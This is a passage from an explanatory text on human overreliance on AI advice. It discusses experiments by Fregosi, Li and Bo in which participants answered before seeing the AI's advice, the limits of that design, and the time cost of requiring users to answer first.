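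Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may reduce overreliance, but the experiments by Fregosi, Li and Bo and their colleagues can't establish that, because most or all of their participants answered first. This order let the researchers see how the advice affected people. Bo and colleagues chose it partly because they thought that showing the advice with the question could make overreliance artificially high. If they are right, such experiments understate overreliance in ordinary use, where people often ask a chatbot before they have thought about the question.

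Answering before seeing the AI's answer also has drawbacks. It helps little when the user knows nothing about the question, such as whether two drugs interact, and people who have committed to a wrong answer may be reluctant to give it up. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, many participants kept their wrong answers when the AI offered the right ones with low confidence, but the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted the right ones more readily if they hadn't answered first.

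Answering first also takes time. If it takes one minute per question and an accepted error again wastes 100 minutes, it has to prevent one error in every 100 questions to save as much time as it takes. That is one of the AI's five errors if the AI is right 95% of the time, and its only error if it is right 99% of the time. A designer would do better to require answering first only for decisions where a mistake does far more harm than losing 100 minutes, such as a diagnosis, and only if the user knows enough to answer on their own.
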